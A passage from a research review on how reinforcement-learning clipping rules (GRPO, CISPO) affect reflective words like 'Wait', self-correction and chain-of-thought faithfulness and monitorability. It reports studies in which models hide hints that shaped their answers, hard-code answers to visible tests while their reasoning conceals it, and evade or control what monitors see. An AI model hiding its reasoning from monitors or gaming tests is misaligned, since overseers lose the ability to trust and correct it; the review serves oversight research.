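With the best threshold for each model, either 0.7 or 0.9, responses became 8.4–18.7% shorter on average, and average accuracy changed by less than one point. But on the hard problems of AIME 2024, accuracy fell in all five models with a threshold of 0.9, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. Each drop could be noise, since the test has only 30 questions, but a drop in all five models suggests that some of the more predictable "wait"s were useful.

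Qi and colleagues found that most clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15. Blocking "wait" when its probability was below 0.1 had no consistent effect on accuracy, so many of the "wait"s most exposed to the upper clip seem unnecessary in a finished reasoning model. The model may have used other words. When Liu, Shen and colleagues resampled a response from the start of a reflection, the model sometimes wrote "Let me double-check" instead.

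The result also provides little evidence about the early training that concerned MiniMax, when reflective words are still rare. A "Wait" that doesn't change one answer could still help the model learn a habit that is useful later.

In another experiment, closer to this question, the same team trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with a reward that favoured short correct answers, and blocked "wait" below 0.3 in some of the training responses.

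| Share of training responses with blocking | Average accuracy on three benchmarks | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.6 | 4,293 |
| 25% | 65.7 | 3,613 |
| 50% | 65.2 | 3,631 |
| 75% | 64.8 | 5,342 |
| 100% | 62.3 | 3,593 |

Accuracy fell steadily as blocking increased. When blocking was applied in every response, accuracy ended below the 63.2% the model had scored before training. Improbable "wait"s may therefore matter more during training than in the finished model. The team suspects that blocking also shortened failed attempts, which gave the model less to learn from. Blocking is more drastic than masking an update because it removes the word before the model can continue from it.

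*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) suppresses reflective words more broadly. It argues that models reflect too readily because reinforcement learning teaches them to reflect without teaching them when reflection is necessary. GRPO's shared advantage could contribute to this, since it also rewards reflection that only confirms an earlier step.

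### Reflection after an answer

Models often keep reasoning after they reach an answer, and reflection appears least productive at that stage. *First Try Matters* found that most of this reflection confirms the existing answer, and that usually less than 2% of it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The later reflection was still useful, because stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer cut token use by about 30% but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%.

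In two models, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the first answer by 7.7 and 4.6 percentage points, but increased the gain from later reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Adding examples of successful correction to the training data didn't help either. The researchers trained two models to imitate responses to the same problems. The share of responses that corrected a wrong answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Whatever the share, the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed at 5–6% in one model and about 4% in the other.

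This seems to conflict with Tsui's result, in which a few thousand reasoning examples greatly reduced the blind spot, but the difference may come from how much reflection the models had already been exposed to. Tsui compared a model before and after training on such examples, while every training set in *First Try Matters* contained repeated reflection, including the set without corrections. A model may need some examples of reflection to start rechecking its work, but gain little from more examples in which rechecking corrects a mistake.

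In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ make after giving an answer. R1's checks fixed only five wrong answers, all by correcting the format. QwQ's checks fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

The team then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself and cut off each response after the first wrong answer. They used instructions and examples to prompt the model to identify the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This fixed 43 of the 62 cases, or 69.3%, so the models could solve many problems that they had failed to correct with their usual checks. But the prompt also gave them another attempt, and R1 had solved 87% of the AIME problems in the study, so a plain retry might have fixed some of these cases.

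### Whether the answer depends on the written step

A correction can also appear in the text without affecting the answer. To measure how much each step matters, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly alter the numbers in it, ask the model for its answer immediately, and record how much its confidence in the original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, then average the sizes of the two changes.

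Suppose a model is about to answer £8 and the researchers change "4 × £2 = £8" to "4 × £2 = £9". With the earlier steps intact, its confidence in £8 falls from 0.95 to 0.93. With the earlier steps altered, it falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The score is (0.02 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.11. (These numbers are invented.)

Most steps score much lower. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. In another model, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Some of the steps with very low scores were self-checks. One test used cases in which the earlier reasoning contained errors and the self-check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues changed the model's internal activity while it processed the check, which led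 it to the right answer in at most about 51% of these cases.

The method works better for calculations than for markers such as "Wait, let me check." That phrase contains no number to alter, and any benefit would come from the text after it, which the method cuts off by asking for an answer immediately. A low score for a check therefore doesn't show that the "Wait" before it was useless. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, cites both this study and the one by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro as evidence that apparent moments of insight don't necessarily improve performance.

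Chen and colleagues replaced a reasoning step with an incompatible one, let the model regenerate everything after it, and measured how often the final answer became wrong. They scored a step as more necessary the more often this happened. On ten questions, steps averaged 0.41 out of 1, and the average rose to 0.88 after they removed the less necessary steps. They conclude that much of the original text was redundant.

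But this is almost the same procedure as planting an error. If the model notices the bad step and repairs it, the answer doesn't change and the original step gets a low score. Chen and colleagues count this as redundancy, though Silver and colleagues would count it as recovery. A model that corrects itself well will therefore seem to write many unnecessary steps, and a clipping rule that improved self-correction could make the reasoning look more redundant.

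### Capacity, frequency and the clipping rule

The experiments suggest that the frequency of markers matters most when it is very low. Models that rarely recheck their work leave errors they could fix, and adding a single "Wait" can make a large difference. Models that already frequently recheck their work gain little from another marker and lose little when the improbable ones are removed. If so, a clipping rule that kept a base model from learning to write "Wait" could seriously hurt its accuracy, while one that halved the word's frequency in a model that already rechecks its work might hardly affect accuracy. No single experiment has tested this across the whole range of frequencies.

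None of these studies compares clipping rules, and the training of the models they use limits what they can show about clipping:

| Models | What is known about clipping |
|---|---|
| R1 | GRPO with a very loose clip in the first reinforcement-learning stage |
| Models distilled from R1 | No clip of their own, because they learned by imitation |
| Models trained by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | GRPO |
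| Qwen3 | GRPO, followed by further training |

About half of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested were distilled, as were three of the five in the main blocking experiment. The behaviour of distilled models reflects clipping only indirectly.

Chen and colleagues also analysed MiniMax-M2, a later model from the company that introduced CISPO. Unlike in the earlier models they studied, self-checking was more common in M2's correct responses than in its wrong ones, though it still rarely identified the cause of an error. This is consistent with the idea that keeping the updates for reflective words improves their use. But M2 differs from R1 in too many other ways to attribute the result to the clipping rule, even if MiniMax trained it with CISPO, as it did M1.

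## Faithfulness and monitorability of reasoning after training

A chain of thought is useful for overseeing a model only if it shows what determined the answer, or at least helps predict what the model will do. No known study trains models under different clipping rules and then measures either property. Any link between clipping and oversight is therefore still a hypothesis, and the evidence on it comes from studies that changed something else about training.

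*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) changes the reward to encourage faithful reasoning in a model that answers from retrieved documents, but keeps GRPO's usual clip. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares GRPO with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. On a test of whether the reasoning logically supports the conclusion, GRPO scored 56.4% higher than DPO in 14-billion-parameter models, while the two scored about the same in 1.5-billion-parameter models. This comparison doesn't isolate the clip's effect, because the methods differ in many other ways. The test also doesn't establish that the reasoning produced the conclusion, only that it supports it.

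### Hint tests

A hint test measures faithfulness by planting a clue in the prompt. Suppose the pens question comes with the note "A teacher thinks the answer is £9". If a model answers £8 without the note and £9 with it, the note probably changed the answer. Researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the note:

faithfulness score = responses that acknowledge the clue ÷ responses in which the clue changed the answer

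*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how often models acknowledge the clues they use in reaching an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rate at first, but the gains levelled off.

In a newer test, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026, *Faithfulness as Information Flow*) added hints to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and had four language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Among responses whose answer had changed, the reasoning acknowledged this influence in 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. A reader would have missed the hint in the rest.

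The two scores come from different sets of questions, because each model is scored only on those where a hint changed its answer. If sampling is random, some answers also change by chance. These cases lower the score even though the hint had no influence for the reasoning to mention.

A hint test also covers only the clue that researchers thought of planting. Jia and colleagues therefore propose three general requirements for a prompt *P*, a chain of thought *C* and an answer *A*:

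- Sufficiency: *H(A | C)*, the uncertainty about the answer once the reasoning is known, is low.
- Completeness: *I(P; A | C)*, the information that the prompt adds about the answer once the reasoning is known, is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

If the model works out £8 and then answers £9, its reasoning is incomplete, because only the prompt explains the answer. If it invents arithmetic that ends in £9 but would have answered £9 whatever it wrote, the text meets the first two requirements and fails the third. If it does rely on the invented arithmetic, the text would meet all three, even though it never mentions the teacher. The general measures therefore complement hint tests but cannot replace them.

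These quantities are also difficult to estimate. One of Jia and colleagues' measures of necessity, which compares the model's answers with and without access to its reasoning, ranked the two models in the opposite order from the hint test. Measures based on how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text agreed with the hint test, so the team relies mainly on those.

### Monitor tests

A monitor test checks whether a reader, usually another language model, can detect a particular behaviour from the reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) treats this as a separate question from faithfulness. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a broader definition that also counts evidence from a system's actions and outputs.

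To run such a test, researchers give a model tasks on which it sometimes misbehaves and independently determine which responses are bad, for example by running hidden tests on the model's code. They then show the reasoning to the monitor and compare its verdicts with the known answers. Recall is the share of bad responses that the monitor catches.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor during training. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the monitor's recall, or the share of bad responses it caught, rose from 1.4% before this extra training to 37.4% after it. A model could earn the reward by copying its output into its reasoning, but recall was still 35.6% after the team removed copied text.

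Other gains were much smaller. On a scale from 0 to 4, monitorability rose from 3.48 to 3.65 on GPQA and from 3.63 to 3.69 on AIME problems. Bakker and Anwar tested the method partly on models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through earlier training, which may be why recall on MBPP started so low.

A monitor can get high recall by flagging everything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the monitor's accuracy on bad and good responses, so guessing scores 50%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the monitor's balanced accuracy before the extra training was 63.2%, not far above guessing.

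### Changing the update without changing the clip

Jia and colleagues also ran the training experiments that come closest to a test of clipping. They changed how the model learns from each batch, but not the responses, rewards or advantages. Their most consistently effective change, CoT Gradient, updates the model's parameters only through calculations at the positions of the written reasoning. It does not alter the computed probabilities, so it does not directly change any token's ratio.

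They compared it with ordinary GRPO-style training on three tasks:

| Task | Available shortcut | Ordinary training | CoT Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with "a Stanford professor guessed" and a number that is right 75% of the time | Repeat the guess | The model followed wrong guesses more and more, and its reasoning seldom contained them | The guess appeared in the reasoning much more often |
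| Repairing code to pass visible tests | Hard-code the answers to those tests | The reasoning almost never showed the hard-coding | The reasoning usually showed it |
| Mathematics, with wrong hints added only after training | Adopt the hint | Mentions became rarer among responses that followed the hint | Mentions remained common |

The arithmetic result is weaker than it looks, because Jia and colleagues counted any chain of thought that contained the guessed number as mentioning the guess. The guess is usually right, so a model that works out the answer without using it will usually write the same number. They therefore also altered the guess in the prompt and in the reasoning separately. After ordinary training, the answer depended more on the guess in the prompt than on the one in the reasoning. With CoT Gradient, it depended at least about as much on the reasoning as on the prompt.

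In the code task, the model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones under every method. CoT Gradient made the cheating visible in the model's reasoning but did not stop it. The ordinary model's reasoning contained generic remarks about unusual inputs, and its final code then included a table of hard-coded answers.

In the mathematics experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model saw no hints during training and so had no shortcut to hide, yet ordinary reinforcement learning made it less likely to mention a hint that it later followed. CoT Gradient reversed this trend without reducing accuracy on questions without hints. Models trained with either method followed wrong hints at similar rates. A change to the update rule can therefore affect what a reader learns from the model's reasoning while accuracy stays the same, so comparing CISPO and GRPO on accuracy alone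 could miss such an effect.

This makes an effect of clipping plausible but doesn't establish one. CoT Gradient is designed to favour the path through the written reasoning, whereas clipping selects tokens by how far their probabilities have moved. The mathematics runs all used clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.28, so they don't show how other bounds would affect the results.

### When training leaves the reasoning unused

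Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers without making the model depend more on its reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, rewarding only the outcome, and scored its reasoning in two ways.

The test for causal importance cuts the reasoning off after each token, makes the model answer at once, and compares the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. The score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two probabilities, which is zero when they are equal. The test for sufficiency removes the answer from the reasoning and gives the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if the second model gives the same answer both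 times.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had practically settled on its answer before it began writing. Where both scores ended low, training the model to answer directly produced similar or better accuracy. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

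These results suggest a limit on what any clipping rule could achieve. Keeping the updates for "Wait" may teach a model to write the word, but it creates no incentive to rely on written reasoning when the model can answer without it. Other changes to the objective may not help either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that GRPO had similar scores to Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes some of GRPO's averaging and scaling.

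Starting conditions seem to matter more. Tasks where the model's reasoning was causally important before training tended to be the ones where it was important afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.40), and the link was stronger for sufficiency (0.62). A small amount of training on good worked examples before reinforcement learning raised both scores substantially. Kou and colleagues found that the use of "wait" also depends heavily on earlier examples, so any effect of clipping on these scores or on the use of "wait" could be small compared with the effect of starting conditions.

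Other studies are more favourable to reinforcement learning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that monitorability can improve without being rewarded. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan, Wang and colleagues, tested whether a monitor could detect particular behaviours in frontier models, and found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. These findings may differ from the less favourable ones partly because the studies measured different things. A monitor can detect a behaviour from a single revealing sentence, even though the causal importance of the reasoning depends on the whole text.

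### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and recent models

Clipping affects only the reinforcement-learning stage, but earlier training stages also put pressure on monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two proxies for monitorability: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain, called controllability. A model that is good at either could leave a monitor with less information.

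Models get better at reasoning without written steps as the base model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the correlation with perplexity. Developers lower perplexity mainly through larger and better pretraining, so this trend would continue whichever clipping rule they used later.

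In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell as models received more post-training. The Decoder put the fall at more than a factor of ten in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. OpenAI later said that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise controllability. The effect may depend on what the model is trained to do. Rewarding only correct answers does little to teach a model to follow instructions about its reasoning, whereas more varied training might. No one has varied the clipping rule in either kind of training.

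Tests of finished models show that they have quickly become better at working without written steps. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, graded by how long they would take a strong student. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The previous best was about six minutes. In simulated tests, recent models were also better than earlier ones at avoiding detection by a monitor that saw only their actions.

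AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties weakened faster than they had anticipated. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also both reported lower monitorability for recent models than for earlier ones. These comparisons are between whole models that differ in size, architecture, data and training, so they cannot show how much any one training choice contributed.

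A model that can work without writing through a problem that takes a student 40 minutes doesn't need to write anything to solve one like the pens question, so any "Wait" it writes there is optional. Written revision is more likely to reflect how the model reaches its answer when a problem is too long for it to solve without writing. As models improve, fewer problems will be that long for them.

### Fewer visible changes of mind

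If clipping affects oversight, it probably does so by changing the text in one of four ways. The most obvious is that a rule that limits the model's use of "Wait" could leave fewer places where a reader can see the model change course. The model may mention a hint in such a place, as in this invented passage: "That comes to £8. Wait, the teacher thinks it's £9, so I may have miscounted." Without the second sentence, the reader would see a calculation of £8 followed by an unexplained £9. Findings from von Recum and colleagues and from *ReasoningFlow* suggest that expressions of doubt can also direct a reader to errors.

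Models can reveal misbehaviour in their reasoning without changing course. In Jia and colleagues' code task, the useful evidence was the table of hard-coded answers in the reasoning, which could appear without a phrase signalling a correction. Models also revise silently, so a lack of written revisions does not mean that the model never changed course. Token-level clipping did not cause the loss of backtracking that Maniparambil and colleagues observed, and they did not test whether a monitor found the later text less informative.

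Without training a model, researchers could test whether visible revision helps monitors. They could take existing chains of thought and delete each abandoned step and the words that reject it, leaving only the final version. If monitors did just as well on the edited text, it would not matter for oversight whether clipping reduced visible revision. Clipping would also not affect oversight in this way if models trained with GRPO and CISPO revised equally often.

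### More checks that inform nobody

A rule that keeps every update could have the opposite problem of spreading useless checks faster, leaving the reader with more passages like "Wait, let me check that. Yes, £8." In *First Try Matters*, most reflection was already of this kind. In the code task, the ordinary model's remarks about unusual inputs looked like careful checking and gave no sign of what the model was about to do.

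Such passages could dilute a text and so lower its causal-importance score. In an invented example, a response has 100 tokens, and the probability of its final answer is 0.05 at each of the first 60 cut-off points and 0.95 from then on. Its score is about 0.43, with the divergence measured in bits. If the model adds 100 tokens of checking that leave the probability at 0.95, the score halves to about 0.21. A revision that changes the answer raises the score instead, because the final answer stays improbable until the revision occurs.

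A lower average does not necessarily make monitoring harder, though, because the revealing sentence is still there and a language model can read a few hundred extra tokens with little compute. Human readers may tire or skim, but the studies described here used language models as monitors. Reflective words are often more common in wrong responses. If useless checks are too, a rule that keeps every update would also remove them faster.

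CISPO might make reasoning harder to monitor than GRPO does by producing more empty checks. To test this, researchers could add empty checks to existing chains of thought and measure monitors' recall and false alarms. If neither changed, the hypothesis would be wrong. If they got worse, researchers would still have to show that CISPO produces more empty checks than GRPO does, which they could not do by counting occurrences of "Wait".

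### Drift away from ordinary wording

A monitor can use only the text it can interpret. If CISPO helps "Wait" become more common, it could do the same for an odd abbreviation that happens to appear in correct responses. Over many batches, the model's wording might move away from ordinary language.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make reasoning harder to read. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero mixed languages in its chains of thought. In the stage of R1's training that used the very loose clip, DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language. Huang and colleagues saw more out-of-place words when they rewarded entropy directly. Neither result isolates the effect of clipping, because DeepSeek changed both the reward and the clip in the same model, and Huang and colleagues used an entropy bonus designed to favour improbable words.

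According to the equations, GRPO's clip delays the rise in a token's probability more than it prevents it, so CISPO would increase the drift at a given training step but might not increase it at a given level of accuracy. Ordinary words also have an advantage, because the model already gives them high probabilities and samples them far more often during training.

Researchers could test this by measuring how well a fixed reference model predicts the reasoning from matched GRPO and CISPO runs at checkpoints with the same accuracy. The route would be false if the text from both runs were equally predictable and monitors understood it equally well. The sufficiency measure that Jia and colleagues use could help because it also relies on an outside model, which tries to infer the answer from the reasoning.

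### More text for a monitor to read

MiniMax originally complained that clipping kept a model from developing long chains of thought. If a looser rule lengthens them, a monitor may have more evidence to work with, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. In the experiments by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, reasoning also tended to gain causal importance and sufficiency on tasks where it grew longer. The added text was probably not mostly empty checks made after the model had settled on an answer, because those would have lowered causal importance.

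Models also seem to have less control over their reasoning when it is longer. OpenAI found this, and so did AISI in recent tests. 凤凰网 reports that newer models can follow an instruction to leave certain content out of their reasoning, but struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

None of this shows that length itself improves monitoring. Harder problems require more writing, and the model is also less able to solve them without writing out its reasoning, so difficulty could explain both the longer responses and the better monitoring. The link from clipping to length is also uncertain. In DLER, the choice of questions made responses long, but raising the upper clipping bound did not. Longer text filled with empty checks would bring back the problem of dilution, so added length could help or harm a monitor depending on its content.

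Researchers could hold question difficulty constant by comparing one model's long and short responses to the same question. If a monitor did no better with the longer responses, length alone would not help oversight. The choice between CISPO and GRPO would also not affect oversight through length if both produced reasoning of equal length once they reached the same accuracy.

### Protecting revision or rewarding it

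In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe readable reasoning as an imperfect but promising opportunity for oversight that may be fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, asks companies to share evidence of how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. A clipping rule is part of the training method, so a developer choosing between GRPO and CISPO should compare the readability of visible revisions as well as accuracy and stability.

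One objection to trying to preserve visible doubt is that if developers reward phrases such as "Wait" or "I'm not sure", a model can earn the reward by writing them whether or not it is uncertain. Something similar can happen with more sophisticated targets. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), researchers used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model towards higher scores on faithfulness measures. They then read the examples whose scores had changed most. In some, the reasoning had become more consistent with the answer or more concise, but in others it was a post-hoc rationalisation, justifying an answer it had not produced.

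Grading a model's reasoning during training does not always noticeably reduce monitorability. In some of its reinforcement-learning runs, OpenAI accidentally let the language models that scored responses see the chains of thought. It found little sign that this had made the trained models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. However, accidentally showing the reasoning to graders puts less pressure on it than deliberately rewarding doubt, so the finding offers only limited reassurance about rewarding doubt.

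The objection is strongest against rewards for particular words. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added rewards for causal importance and sufficiency to the reward for a correct answer, and both properties improved without reducing accuracy. A model cannot score well on causal importance just by adding "Wait", because the probability of its answer has to depend on what it writes. Bakker and Anwar's results also favour rewarding information over wording. But both methods improve the measures they train on, or closely related ones, so an independent hint test or monitor test would be stronger evidence.

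Changing the clipping rule is a milder step than adding either kind of reward. With CISPO, a developer could stop masking updates for "Wait" without rewarding the model for sounding uncertain. The existing reward would still determine which uses of the word training reinforces. If that reward cannot distinguish a useful correction from an empty one, CISPO will not either.
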